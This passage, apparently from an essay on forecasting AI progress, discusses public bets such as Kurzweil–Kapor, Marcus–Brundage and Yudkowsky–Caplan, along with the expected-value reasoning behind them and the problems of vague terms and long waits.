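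Suppose Ruth gives Karim a 30% chance of winning and Karim gives himself 75%. Ruth expects to gain 0.7 × $500 − 0.3 × $500 = $200, and Karim expects to gain $250. They can't both be right, but both have a reason to accept the bet. The result should also shift both their views, because a win for Karim is 2.5 times as likely on his view as on Ruth's, and a loss is 2.8 times as likely on hers as on his.

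People who don't want to bet can publish their predictions as conditional forecasts. For example, if computing growth falls below 1.6-fold, one side might put the chance of a 20-point rise over the next two years at 30% and the other at 75%. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because they are more useful to people making decisions.

When a bet's terms are vague, the winner can depend on how they are interpreted. Cannell and another LessWrong user discussed a bet on how much computing a dollar would buy, but didn't make it. Cannell later said he probably should have accepted a narrow version about the flagship GPU, because the H100's price had risen about as much as its speed. He might well have lost a bet judged on Epoch AI's data for all AI chips.

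### Existing bets on AGI dates

One of the oldest bets still running dates from 2002, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges try to tell a computer from a person through conversation. The bet's rules require judges to interview each candidate for two hours, so fooling people in a short chat doesn't count. Whoever wins, the bet won't settle whether AI can do people's jobs.

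Marcus has a bet that comes due sooner. He and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, listed ten difficult tasks at the end of 2024. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage expects to come out ahead only if he thinks AI's chance of success is above 91%, though he may also have been willing to pay for the publicity. By Marcus's count, no system had done more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

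Bets on very powerful AI are also difficult because the winner may not be able to enjoy the money. Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan dealt with this in 2017 by having Caplan pay $100 at the start. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. These terms amount to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so we can't conclude that Yudkowsky thought the chance of AI ending the world by then was as high as 50%.

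People also have to wait years to learn anything from a long bet. Timothy Lee and a friend bet on the future of self-driving cars in 2010, and Lee had to wait until 2026 to win. Yearly bets on chips, costs and ability would give both sides results while they could still use them.

Bets are a poor test of extreme confidence. The essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* gives AGI less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving before the end of 2032. Someone who believes that should expect to profit from risking $1,000 to win $2, but few people would tie up $1,000 for years for so little, however sure they were.
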